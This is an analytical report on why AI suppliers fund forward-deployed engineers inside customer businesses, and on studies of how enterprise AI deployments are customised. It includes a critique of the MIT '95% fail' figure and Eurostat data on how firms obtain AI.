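In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced about $9 billion in total for organisations that send engineers to work inside customers' businesses. They may be spending this much because general models rarely fit a business without expensive customisation. They may also be buying market share, making up for customers' lack of skilled staff, or doing by hand what their products will soon do as standard. The limited evidence suggests that much of the custom code is temporary, but each new team still needs its own connectors and tests.

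### The role at Palantir and OpenAI

Forward-deployed engineering began at Palantir, which sells data software to governments and large companies. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, reports that until 2016 Palantir had more forward-deployed engineers, whom it called "Deltas", than ordinary software engineers. One former Delta worked on Airbus's final assembly line. The engineers alternate between the customer's team and the supplier's product team, so what they learn on site can end up in the product. Many start-ups also use them to win over customers who doubt they could make a product work.

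OpenAI's team of forward deployed engineers grew from two people to about 140 by August 2026, according to *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026). The engineers spend about half their time with customers, though those in Japan spend about 80%. On one Japanese project, which moves old business software to newer technology, an engineer might spend one day asking the payments team what must not break, the next turning the answers into tests, and another writing the new code.

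### From first visit to hand-over at a chip maker

One of the best-documented engagements is OpenAI's work for a large, unnamed semiconductor company. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's team, described it in an October 2026 post on OpenAI's *AI Adoption* page. AI原生Lab's *在OpenAI当FDE是什么体验？* includes a full Chinese translation of the post.

In mid-2025 OpenAI sent about 15 engineers to a customer to work on more than ten uses of AI in verification, the process of checking that a chip design works. Verification can take up 70% of the work on a chip. Some of the engineers had joined OpenAI only days earlier and had never worked on chips. They joined the customer's verification team and studied chip design in their spare time. They and the customer's engineers built evaluation sets to check whether a model could write useful tests and correctly diagnose a failing chip.

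They then wrote separate software around the model for each use. Within three to six months, all of these systems were in production with a first group of users. Jarvis reports that AI shortened some debugging from weeks to hours and cut about 48% from the time needed to write directed tests, which each check one particular behaviour. He does not explain how the team measured these savings, or what the chip maker's engineers could have achieved with the same model on their own.

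At that point, each system still needed too much custom integration to copy to another team. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had improved, so one engineer rebuilt an application around it, and the team then moved the other applications to Codex too. Features became plug-ins that several teams could share and a central AI group could manage. About 90% of the custom code in each project disappeared. Extending a system to another team might now require only new connectors and a new evaluation set. In one example from August 2026, the first deployment took two months, and deploying to a second team took one day.

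Jarvis gives few details of the hand-over, but Amazon describes how it should work at AWS. The customer's engineers first watch, then build alongside the AWS team, and finally run the system alone. AWS leaves them with documentation, operating instructions and a structured description of their company's data that agents can use.

### The ventures of 2026

Three of the four organisations have published figures for their spending. The money and staff figures for Anthropic's venture come from press reports.

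| Organisation | Announced | Money | Staff | Intended customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's venture, later named Ode | 4 May | About $1.5 billion | About 160 in August | Mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | 11 May | More than $4 billion | About 200 in August | Organisations with complex operations, starting with long-standing customers |
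| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | 30 June | $1 billion | Thousands | Organisations past the experimental stage, especially in finance, government and regulated industries |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | 2 July | $2.5 billion | 6,000 | Microsoft's customers worldwide, including Unilever and the London Stock Exchange Group |

OpenAI controls its Deployment Company, in which 19 investment firms and consultancies are partners. According to OpenAI (2026), the company can use its money to expand and to buy other firms. Its first deal was for Tomoro, a British consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. OpenAI's lawyers, Slaughter and May, describe the purchase in the past tense, which suggests that it has closed. In July the company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that this would bring the number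 of engineers to "hundreds", while Ojstersek gives about 200 people for August, excluding OpenAI's original team of 140.

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names its partners, including the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, but not the amount committed. Fortune (2026) reported about $1.5 billion in committed capital. SentiSense's *Blackstone, Anthropic, Hellman & Friedman Launch Ode with Anthropic AI* gives the same figure as both an investment and a valuation, which are different things. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three lead partners committed about $300 million each. If $1.5 billion is the total, the other investors committed about $600 million. Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced in July that the new company was named Ode and that its core was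 Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May.

AWS's $1 billion covers credits, marketing funds and money for partner firms as well as engineers, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Reports differ on the size of a deployment. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon's AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*, mentions "five to six pods of engineers", while Quartz (2026) and CIO Dive describe pods of five or six engineers. Pods of five or six are more likely, since two outlets report them and six teams would be a lot for one customer. Amazon advertises deployments in "days", but Quartz reports cycles of about 45 days, and the National Football League's project took weeks.

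Microsoft puts its investment at $2.5 billion, although TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* gives $3.5 billion, citing CNBC. *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the 'Frontier Company'* (Foley, 2026) reports that the unit appears to be a reorganisation of Microsoft's existing consulting groups, so the $9 billion total probably overstates the new spending on this kind of work.

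### Job postings

Job advertisements for forward-deployed engineers have risen quickly from a very low base. Postings on the job site Indeed rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 in April 2026, according to Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026). *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) also uses Indeed's data and reports a rise of over 800% in nine months of 2025. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, which counts listings that mention the role in the title or description, found about 300 in 2022 and 2023, and more than 5,000 by early 2026.

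*One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports the most recent figures, from the labour-data firm Lightcast. Postings for these engineers from January to August 2026 were up more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, while postings for all technology jobs rose 13%. The median advertised salary was over $188,000, compared with about $145,000 for ordinary software engineers. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* shows that all software postings were still 28% below their February 2020 level on 1 May 2026.

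Part of the rise is probably due to new titles for existing kinds of jobs. Mahesh Kumar, marketing chief of the data company Acceldata, argues in TechRadar that some of these jobs would previously have gone to "solution architects" or "technical consultants". Postings also count vacancies, not hires, so they are better evidence of what suppliers want to do than of how much deployment work is under way.

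### Why suppliers pay for the work

The argument that suppliers send engineers to gain market share is easiest to make for Microsoft. Lane Shelton of the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft told Foley that free deployment is "the customer acquisition cost", which Microsoft recovers by charging for the use of its AI services. In his view, Microsoft used the same method to move customers to its cloud. Axios adds that suppliers find it harder to win on model quality alone as the leading models become more alike.

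Profit margins on the engineers' work would help to test this. A supplier that loses money on deployments and recovers it from usage charges is subsidising the work to win customers. If customers pay the full cost, they presumably think they need the work. None of the four suppliers' announcements gives a margin.

Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) uses accounts from before Palantir's 2020 stock-market listing to calculate a gross margin of about 72% for 2018 and 67% for 2019, which is normal for a software company. But sales and marketing cost nearly as much as the gross profit. A supplier that records its engineers' early visits to customers as a sales expense can report a high gross margin even if each new customer takes months of work.

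The Spanish bank BBVA offers some evidence that customers lack skills. Its staff had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk. According to 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立"FDE公司"*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, one OpenAI engineer then showed them a different design, in which some agents check the work of others. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA already had the local knowledge, so it mainly gained know-how about building with models, which a course or a good manual might also teach. But BBVA is an investor in the Deployment Company, and a better model also helped. Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's technology chief, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices* that the bank's system improved sharply between GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5.

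A shortage of skills cannot explain all of the work, though. OpenAI has as much expertise in its own models as anyone, and its internal data agent still took two engineers three months to build. Researchers could test how much a skills shortage explains by checking whether customers with strong engineering teams need as much help as those without, and whether customers need help again for their second project.

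Some of the work makes up for weaknesses in the general model. A large telecoms company wanted OpenAI to extend its customer-support system to phone calls, but OpenAI's voice model scored only about 60% on the tests that mattered most. The engineers and the customer defined what the model had to do, and OpenAI's researchers improved it. Six months later, it scored over 90%. This first project was slow and difficult, but other companies now get the improved model as a standard feature of Presence, OpenAI's product for support agents.

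How far this can go depends on how much of each project the next customer can reuse. If the first deployment costs F, and each later one needs a share c of that work, then n customers cost

F × (1 + c × (n − 1))

With ten customers, the total is 1.9F if c is 10%, and the supplier is close to selling a product. If c is 90%, the total is 9.1F and the supplier is a consultancy.

OpenAI's chip project suggests a low value for c, since 90% of the custom code was removed. But code is only part of the cost, because someone still has to interview staff, arrange permissions and settle which answers are right. The fall from two months to one day was for a second team, apparently at the same company, so the two teams would already share much of their data and many security rules. The time needed at a second company would be better evidence. OpenAI's job advertisement *Design Verification, Forward Deployed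 Engineering* describes turning early deployments into methods that work across the chip industry, but gives no figures.

OpenAI's engineers spent six weeks with accountants getting its tax software to 90% precision and recall on forms for rental property. Jarvis reports that the methods they developed made it easier to add other complicated forms. Tax forms are the same for every accounting firm in a country, so this work should be easier to reuse for other firms than a connector to one firm's database.

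Kumar sees demand for these engineers as a sign of an immature market, and expects it to fall as suppliers build what they learn into their products. His company sells data software, so he has some interest in that outcome. Even if he is right that each task will need fewer engineers, their total number could keep growing. When a colleague asked Jarvis what the team would do once Codex could handle months of its work in one go, he said they would find harder problems. Headcounts and job postings are therefore weak evidence of whether the work is temporary. A better measure would be whether the engineer-days per customer fall from year to year for one kind of deployment, such as refunds or credit checks.

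### Customers too small for a team

At the median advertised salary, a pod of five or six engineers costs about $116,000 to $139,000 for 45 days, before travel, benefits and any profit. If the shop from the earlier examples handles ten refunds a day, and an agent saves a $20-an-hour clerk five minutes on each, the shop would save about $6,100 a year and need 19 years to recover even the lower figure. For the chip maker, 15 engineers for six months would cost about $1.4 million in salaries, which could be a bargain if they speed up most of the work on a new chip.

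The supply of engineers is limited too. OpenAI typically places one to five engineers with a customer, according to 赵. If all of the roughly 340 people in OpenAI's two teams were engineers, and each customer got three, they could serve about 113 customers at once, out of more than a million businesses that use OpenAI's products.

Palantir's history suggests that this way of selling favours large accounts. In 2019 its top 20 customers provided 67% of its revenue, an average of $24.8 million each, according to the company filing cited in chrisxwan's *Palantir goes public (pt. 1)*. FDE Pulse (2026) found that only two of 134 job postings, a small sample, came from employers that focus on small and medium-sized businesses.

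Ode is meant for companies below the top tier, which Anthropic says lack the staff to build such systems themselves. Companies owned by Ode's investors can become customers more easily. One early customer is Chamberlain, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers, where Ode's engineers work in groups of three on a "digital doorman" service that uses home cameras. Chamberlain now expects the business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030, whereas it previously expected at most $160 million. OpenAI has similar ties to companies through its partners, which sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

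AWS is also training consulting firms to do the work with a reusable set of tools, according to Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*. This could lower the price, but probably not enough for a single shop to afford it. Small firms will mostly have to rely on products they can set up themselves, so they have the most to gain if suppliers turn custom work into standard features.

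### Dependence on the supplier

An engineer from a model supplier has little reason to recommend a rival's model. Shelton warns that when a Microsoft engineer helps design a customer's systems, Microsoft's product plans become the customer's architecture. The Decoder describes deeper lock-in as part of OpenAI's strategy.

Reusing standard parts can increase this dependence. When OpenAI replaced the chip maker's custom code with Codex plug-ins, there was less to maintain, but the systems came to rely on Codex. If OpenAI raised its prices or withdrew a feature, as it did with fine-tuning, the customer might have to rebuild the systems. AWS promises to leave its customers self-sufficient, and its description of a company's data stays in the customer's own account. That account is still with AWS, however, and a customer that can run a system without AWS's engineers may not be able to move it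 to another cloud.

Customers may also worry about what the supplier learns. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has warned companies that AI laboratories will absorb their data and eventually compete with them. He has a commercial interest in this warning, because Palantir sells itself as protection against that risk. Fournier says that OpenAI does not train on customers' data unless they explicitly ask it to. But its engineers report the model's weaknesses to the research team, and OpenAI may then obtain other data to fix them. A customer's difficult problem can therefore improve a product that its competitors buy, even if the customer's documents never leave the company.

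Microsoft promises not to train models on customers' data in ways that would give away what sets those customers apart. It also lets customers choose among models from several companies, which reduces their dependence on any one model but not on Microsoft's platform.

A customer can protect itself best before the engineers arrive. The contract can give it ownership of the custom code, the connectors and the evaluation set, and its own staff can help build all three. The evaluation set is especially useful because the customer can run it on a rival's model to see how much accuracy it would lose by switching. Connectors that follow a shared standard such as MCP make this trial easier. The customer also needs at least one employee who understands the system well enough to repair it, or it will have to call the supplier back whenever a database change breaks it.

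## Two studies of which AI deployments work and how they are built

The companies in the earlier cases chose to publish their results, so their experience is weak evidence of how common each kind of customisation is. Two studies from 2025 covered many organisations. In the first, most teams ran their agents on a standard model but wrote their own software around it. The second study's figures do not support its best-known claim, that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. It also reported that tools firms bought succeeded about twice as often as tools they built, but many of the bought tools were custom work too.

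### A standard model inside custom software

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted from April to November 2025. All 20 teams had agents with real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. The main survey results come from the 86 systems that were in production or a pilot.

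Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used models with unchanged weights, and 17 had written their own agent software. At least 11 teams must have done both, because 14 and 17 add up to 11 more than 20, so customisation does not always mean retraining a model. Sixteen teams used workflows whose main steps they had fixed in advance.

One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for a treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The team's software sets the order of these steps, and the model works out how to do each one. Another firm could use the same model with a different sequence of steps.

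Most teams also had people intervene often. In the survey, 68% of the agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed-off environment where software checked its changes.

About 61% of the systems in the survey used a ready-made framework, such as LangChain, compared with three of the 20 in the interviews, but only 29 people answered the survey question about frameworks. A framework supplies components, so its users still have to write code for their own task. Two of the interviewed teams had started with a framework and replaced it with their own code for production.

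### Why teams left the weights alone

Two teams told Pan and colleagues that standard models already met their needs. Others worried about upkeep. Fine-tuning takes a lot of work, and a team has to repeat it when the base model changes. The team also has to find another supplier if its fine-tuning service closes, as OpenAI's did. A prompt is easier to revise and needs far fewer examples.

Products still need upkeep even when the model's weights are left unchanged. Prompts, tests and agent software come to depend on how one model behaves, and even a more capable new model can break them. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

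Six teams used models with changed weights. Two fine-tuned consistently because knowledge of a particular business improved the results, and three fine-tuned only for clients that had suitable data and enough to gain. The sixth used reinforcement learning for biomedical research. Four of the five teams that fine-tuned also used unmodified models in the same system.

Speed was one reason to train a model. Four teams had strict limits on response time, and three of them had changed their model's weights. This fits Google's experience with Smart Paste, although four teams are too few to establish a pattern. Most of the other agents had no such limits, since an agent that takes five minutes can still be ten times faster than the person who would otherwise do the job.

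Training can also make a system harder to change. *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (2026) describes a team that trained a small model to do the work of a complicated set of agents. When the team trained every weight, the model fit the training prompts so closely that it stopped adapting to new instructions. When the team used low-rank adaptation instead, the model learned the work and could still adapt. If a shop trained every weight of its refund assistant, the assistant might not follow a new spending limit in its prompt.

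Suppliers with many customers have more reason to train models. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes a model that Salesforce trained for the agents it sells to businesses, partly to gain more control over cost and customisation than one outside provider would allow. Salesforce's customers and staff describe an agent's job in a special language, and the company turns such descriptions into training tasks. It could presumably reuse those tasks with a later base model, which would make retraining easier. But like Intercom's Apex, Koa is meant for a whole class of work, not for one customer.

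### Private systems and tests for one client

The teams that wrote their own agent software did so partly because their agents needed to work with private databases and internal tools that the frameworks did not support well. Some firms' security rules also banned certain outside software. One team found an agent's basic loop simple enough to write without a framework.

Tests were even harder to standardise. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test tasks with expected answers, and relied on users' feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. The other five built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. One company that makes voice agents could not use the same test set for all its clients, because each client had its own tools and local ways of speaking.

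The insurance team also had little public data to use, so it spent months collecting and labelling examples. Once its agent was running, the team might discover a mistake only when a patient's approval was late or somebody lost money. A programming agent is much easier to check because tests can show whether its code works.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found that even a team with good tests may not know what to fix. They interviewed 19 people who build products on existing models, between February and May 2025. These people tested the whole product, including its search system, prompts and screens. When an answer was wrong, they often could not tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the retrieved passages or the model. The study deliberately recruited people who use existing models, so it cannot confirm that most teams leave the weights alone.

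Pan's figures on that question also have limits. The researchers started with large technology companies in their own professional network and found more teams through them, mostly in the Americas. Even with a random sample of 20, the margin of error on the 70% with unchanged weights would be about 20 percentage points either way. The survey questions were optional, and some percentages are based on fewer than 30 answers.

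The study also had no comparison group of failed agents. It shows what teams with working agents did, but teams whose agents failed might have made the same choices. The agents used models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models can work for longer without help, so the limit of ten steps is probably more out of date than the need for private connections and local tests. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how developers approach the work, and warn against treating them as fixed rates.

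### The origin of the 95% figure

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) came from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops standards for AI agents. The report draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) gave a much larger sample for the study, with 150 executives interviewed and 350 employees surveyed.

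The main figures come from one chart.

| Stage | General assistants, such as ChatGPT | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

*Apparently shares of all the organisations in the sample.*

The 95% is every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom right-hand corner, including the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool. Of the organisations that did pilot one, 25% succeeded (5 out of every 20). Of those that piloted a general assistant, 80% succeeded (40 out of every 50), although the report's text has about 83%.

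The chart doesn't support the claim in Challapally and colleagues' summary that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return". It also doesn't support the version in *MIT report*, an article for Fortune by Estrada (2025), which changed the claim to 95% of pilots failing.

A task-specific tool counted as successfully implemented only if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that broke even, or that would start to pay off in its second year, would have counted as a failure. The appendix defines success more loosely, as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable indicators of performance.

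The strict definition applied only to task-specific tools. General assistants apparently only had to be in use, so the gap between 80% and 25% overstates how much better they did than task-specific tools. Challapally and colleagues also said that general assistants mainly helped individuals and did little for profits, even though staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used AI tools for work.

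Rob Wiblin, of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that the 5% is probably two or three of the 52 organisations. By the same reasoning, the 25% success rate would come from about ten pilots. With so few pilots, the true rate could be close to zero or more than half, so the corrected figure is a poor guide too.

Other surveys have had very different headline results. According to Fortune, the consultancy Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, contrasts the MIT report with one published two months later by the Wharton School, in which 75% of enterprises already saw a positive return. These results do not necessarily conflict, because an organisation could have a positive return overall and still have abandoned several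 pilots.

### Tools that do not retain feedback

Challapally and colleagues blamed most failures on a "learning gap". Correcting an ordinary chatbot does not change the model's weights, so the model can repeat the mistake in a later conversation unless other software saves the correction and supplies it again. One lawyer in the study liked ChatGPT for first drafts but would not use it for sensitive contracts, because it did not retain her clients' preferences or learn from her edits.

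This complaint is believable, and saved notes like those of OpenAI's data agent are one way to address it. But the report has little evidence that missing memory was the main cause of failure. When Challapally and colleagues asked people to rate common barriers, the highest-rated was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about output quality. They based the learning gap on answers to separate questions about what users disliked and what executives wanted.

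The same lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract tool, but she still preferred ChatGPT for drafting. She found the tool's summaries rigid, although its supplier claimed to use the same underlying model. In her case, poor custom software had made a good model less useful. Memory has since become a common feature, and the report mentions an early version in ChatGPT, so a general product could supply part of what these users were missing.

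### The authors' interests

The report proposes closing the learning gap with agents that have lasting memory and are connected by shared standards. It names NANDA as one of the frameworks that would determine which suppliers succeed. According to Wiblin, all four authors worked on AI agents, two as academics developing agent frameworks, one as a product manager at Microsoft and one as the founder of a start-up. He criticises them for not declaring a conflict of interest. The report names Project NANDA on its cover and describes its work in an appendix, but includes no warning that the authors could benefit from the conclusion. Its only named reviewer was also one of its authors.

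Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, suspects that the study is a marketing exercise. He quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor who read the report several times and could not find the basis for the 95% claim. Werbach asked Project NANDA to release the full data or retract the report. Raynovich's own firm has a database of more than 130 companies that report gains from AI, but he admits that it favours successes, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate either.

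A milder critic, msukhareva, writing in the newsletter AI Realist, thought the report served NANDA's agenda but saw "nothing criminal" in researchers identifying a problem and proposing their own standard as the solution. Fortune found no sign that NANDA had skewed the results. The report itself lists many weaknesses, including the small sample, the varying definitions of success and a follow-up period that may have been too short.

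Some of the report's qualitative findings hold up better than its percentages and do not depend on the 5% figure. Buyers complained that suppliers did not understand their approvals or data flows, and that tools did not connect to the software they already used. These complaints match the problems that OpenAI's engineers had to solve at the chip maker and that Pan's teams reported. It is also plausible that many firms got more immediate use from a general assistant than from an expensive specialised tool.

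### Buying, building and customising

The claim that buying works better than building needs the same care. Challapally and colleagues wrote that about 67% of outside partnerships reached deployment, compared with about 33% of internal builds. But a table in the report presents almost the same figures as shares of all deployments, which is a different measure.

Suppose firms start 10 partnerships and 30 internal builds, and six partnerships and three builds reach deployment. Partnerships then account for 67% of deployments and builds for 33%, but their success rates are 60% and 10%. Calculating these rates requires knowing how many projects of each kind firms started, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked precise figures.

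The rates are also hard to reconcile with the chart. If partnerships succeeded 67% of the time and builds 33%, any mixture of the two would succeed at least 33% of the time, which is more than 25%. The two sets of figures are probably based on different definitions of success.

Even if partnerships did better, that may be because the firms or projects differed. Companies that buy may be better at choosing suppliers, and companies that build may be attempting harder tasks that no supplier offers to do. Challapally and colleagues make a similar point about differences between firms. Building has probably also become easier since early 2025, because AI can now write much of the code.

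Above all, the report compares deployments by who did the work, not by how much a tool was changed for its buyer. Its "buy" category includes firms that developed tools jointly with a supplier, and it describes the partnerships as involving customised tools. The most successful buyers demanded "deep customization" to fit their processes and data. The chip maker in OpenAI's case would count as a buyer, even though its first systems were largely code written for it alone.

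This also explains how bought tools could do well even though 17 of Pan's 20 teams wrote their own software. Some of those teams were suppliers. One wrote separate software to suit each client's systems, so the same work was an internal build for the supplier and a purchase for the client.

The report is less clear about how much customisation is best. It recommends deep customisation, but also notes that tools needing extensive changes often stalled at the pilot stage, while the successful ones took little effort to set up. Both could be true if an organisation starts with a small task, such as sorting contracts, and adapts the tool further once people use it. The more successful start-ups in the study worked this way, but nobody compared this approach with a larger first project.

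### Successful deployments in 2026

Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, studied 51 deployments at 41 organisations in seven countries. They conducted at least one hour-long interview per company between August 2025 and February 2026, and also examined internal figures and project documents. Their study describes each project in more detail than the MIT report does, but it includes only systems that had been in use for at least three months and had brought measurable benefits, so it gives no success rate. It also relies mainly on what companies said about themselves.

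In 42% of the deployments, the companies could easily have replaced the model with another. This fits Pan's finding that most of the adaptation happens outside the model, but the choice of model still mattered at least somewhat in most deployments. When Pereira and colleagues asked about the hardest problems, 77% of the answers concerned data quality, redesigning processes or getting people to change how they worked.

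The foreword goes further, claiming that the difference between good and bad outcomes "was never the AI model". The sample cannot establish this because it excludes failed projects, some of which may have needed a better model. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) examines a larger sample, 234 conference talks by people who build agents, but speakers choose which projects to present, so it cannot provide a representative failure rate either.

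Pereira and colleagues also found that 61% of the successful projects had followed at least one failure. Often the first attempt had added AI to a process that already did not work well. A survey taken a year earlier might have counted many of these companies among the 95%.

Pereira and colleagues found a median productivity gain of 71% where the AI handled at least 80% of cases alone and people checked only the exceptions, compared with 30% where people approved its work. But companies probably gave AI more freedom on easier tasks, and the researchers warn that this could explain part of the difference.

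One of their cases shows that a bought system can still need a lot of local work. An American logistics company received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year, some of them by fax or telephone, and seven employees did nothing but process them. Its new system used a standard Microsoft product to read the documents. Before the system could work properly, the company had to clear out hundreds of repetitive invoice templates that nobody had reviewed. Its experts then checked thousands of the system's results and explained each mistake, on top of their normal jobs. Two of its junior IT staff joined the project on the first day so that the company could later run the system without outside help.

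## How far organisations' needs divide the market

The logistics company's invoice system combined a standard Microsoft product with a lot of local work, so it can look like a standard purchase or a custom one depending on which part is considered. Market fragmentation can likewise differ between AI models, the applications that suppliers build on them, and each organisation's own deployment. The evidence suggests that needs specific to one organisation divide deployments a great deal but the market for models fairly little. Applications seem to fall in between, but there is less evidence about them.

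### Models, applications and deployments

Suppose 1,000 shops each use an AI agent to handle refunds. Each agent might run on one of four models. The shops might choose among 20 applications, some designed for clothing shops and others for grocers. But there would be 1,000 different deployments, because every shop has its own order records, spending limit and manager.

A deployment can be unique without being customised. A shop that types its £100 limit into a settings page is still using an off-the-shelf product, while one that pays a programmer to connect the agent to a 20-year-old stock system is customising it. As suppliers add settings and ready-made connectors, shops may no longer need customisation, even if they differ from each other as much as before.

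The market for applications can also divide by industry without dividing by firm. Hospitals need a different product from shops, but a few standard products might serve most hospitals, as NYU Langone's results in Boston suggest.

### When customising is worth the cost

A buyer should customise when the value it loses to poor fit is greater than the yearly cost of customising. Let V be what the AI would be worth to the buyer each year if it did the job perfectly. The standard product captures a share s of that value, the customised one captures a share c, and customising costs K a year. The buyer gains from customising if

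V × (c − s) > K

Suppose the standard product provides 70% of the possible value, a customised one would provide all of it, and customising costs $500,000 a year. A bank that could gain up to $10 million a year would miss out on $3 million with the standard product, so it customises. A small firm that could gain up to $50,000 a year would miss out on only $15,000, so it uses the standard product.

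| Standard product captures | Yearly cost of customising | Bank's loss from poor fit | Small firm's loss from poor fit | Who customises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $500,000 | $3 million | $15,000 | Bank |
| 97% | $500,000 | $300,000 | $1,500 | Neither |
| 70% | $10,000 | $3 million | $15,000 | Both |
| 97% | $10,000 | $300,000 | $1,500 | Bank |

The bank stops customising if the standard product improves to 97%, and the small firm starts if the product stays at 70% but customising becomes much cheaper. AI progress can both improve the standard product and make customising cheaper, since better models fit more jobs from the start and AI can write much of the custom code, as it did for OpenAI's data agent.

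A buyer breaks even at a value of K / (c − s), which is about $1.7 million in the first row of the table and $333,000 in the last. In this example, the two changes together therefore make customising worthwhile for more buyers. But if the cost had fallen only to $50,000, the break-even value would still be about $1.7 million. Progress reduces customisation overall only if it reduces poor fit faster than the cost of fixing it.

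Better models may also increase V by making new work possible. If the standard product captures 97% of V and the bank finds enough new uses to double V to $20 million, the bank loses $600,000 to poor fit. Paying $500,000 to customise would then be worthwhile again, even though the standard product fits as well as before.

Much of the cost of customising comes at the start. A project that costs $1.2 million to build and $100,000 a year to maintain averages $500,000 a year if it lasts three years. If a new general model makes it obsolete after one year, that year costs $1.3 million. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that firms will struggle to recover high upfront costs unless they can spread them over enough use.

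Several buyers can also share the cost. If 50 banks have the same problem, a supplier can spend $500,000 a year on an off-the-shelf application that solves it and charge each bank $10,000, plus a profit. Fragmentation therefore depends on how many buyers share an unmet need, as well as how badly the standard product fits each of them.

The rule leaves out some of the buyer's options, such as changing its procedures to suit the product. Most of Davenport's companies did this, and it might cost the bank less than customising or living with the poor fit. The bank also may not know what share of the value the standard product captures until it tests the product on its own work.

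The share of buyers that customise can be very different from their share of the market's value. Suppose a market consists of one bank with $10 million at stake and 200 small firms with $50,000 each. The bank is 0.5% of the buyers but has half the value. If only the bank customises, a survey that counts each firm equally would show almost no customisation.

### How European firms obtained their AI

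Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has asked firms that use AI how they obtained it. AllThatStats' *Statistical classification of economic activities in the European Community (NACE Rev. 2)*, a copy of the dataset's labels, lists five possible answers:

- the firm's own employees developed it
- the firm's own employees modified commercial software
- the firm's own employees modified open-source software
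- it was commercial software, ready to use
- external providers developed or modified it

In 2021, 53% of the firms that used AI had bought ready-to-use commercial software, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). External providers had developed or modified AI for 38%, 22% had modified open-source software themselves, and 28% had developed their own AI or modified commercial software. Many firms must have obtained AI in more than one of these ways, because the shares add up to 141%.

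Among firms that used AI, large ones were more likely to use adapted versions. External providers had developed or modified the AI for 53% of firms with at least 250 people and 34% of those with 10 to 49. Employees had modified commercial software at 39% of the large firms and 25% of the small ones.

The rule predicts this, since a large firm usually has more at stake. But large firms probably also use more kinds of AI, which gives them more chances to choose each answer. A large firm might have a ready-made translation tool in one department and a custom forecasting system in another.

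In nearly every sector, ready-to-use software was the most common choice, at 40% to 59% of AI users. The exception was information and communication, where 55% had developed their own AI and 44% had modified open-source software. These firms may have had more unusual needs, but they also employ many programmers, so building software costs them less. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

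The answers also match this report's definition of customisation only loosely. "Developed or modified by external providers" covers both a small change to a product and a new system. A firm that bought a standard assistant and later connected it to its own files might still answer "ready to use", although the connector was custom work.

Most importantly, the 2021 figures predate ChatGPT. Eurostat counted image recognition, speech recognition and self-driving machines as AI, and only 1% of all firms used AI to generate language. The share of EU firms using any AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. More than half of the firms using AI in 2025 must therefore have started after the 2021 survey, and they may have obtained their AI differently from earlier users.

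Figures for manufacturers in 2024 also show more buying than building. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI* reports, from Eurostat data, that around 6% used off-the-shelf commercial AI and fewer than 2% developed it in-house. Inzonex describes these as shares of manufacturers that already use AI, but they are probably shares of all manufacturers, because they are so low. Either way, ready-made AI was at least about three times as common as AI developed in-house. The comparison leaves out products that firms bought and then modified.

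Eurostat's *Use of EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026) suggests that larger firms use AI more partly because of economies of scale, while smaller ones often lack the expertise. A small firm may therefore use a standard product because it can't find anyone to adapt it, even if adapting it would be worth the money.

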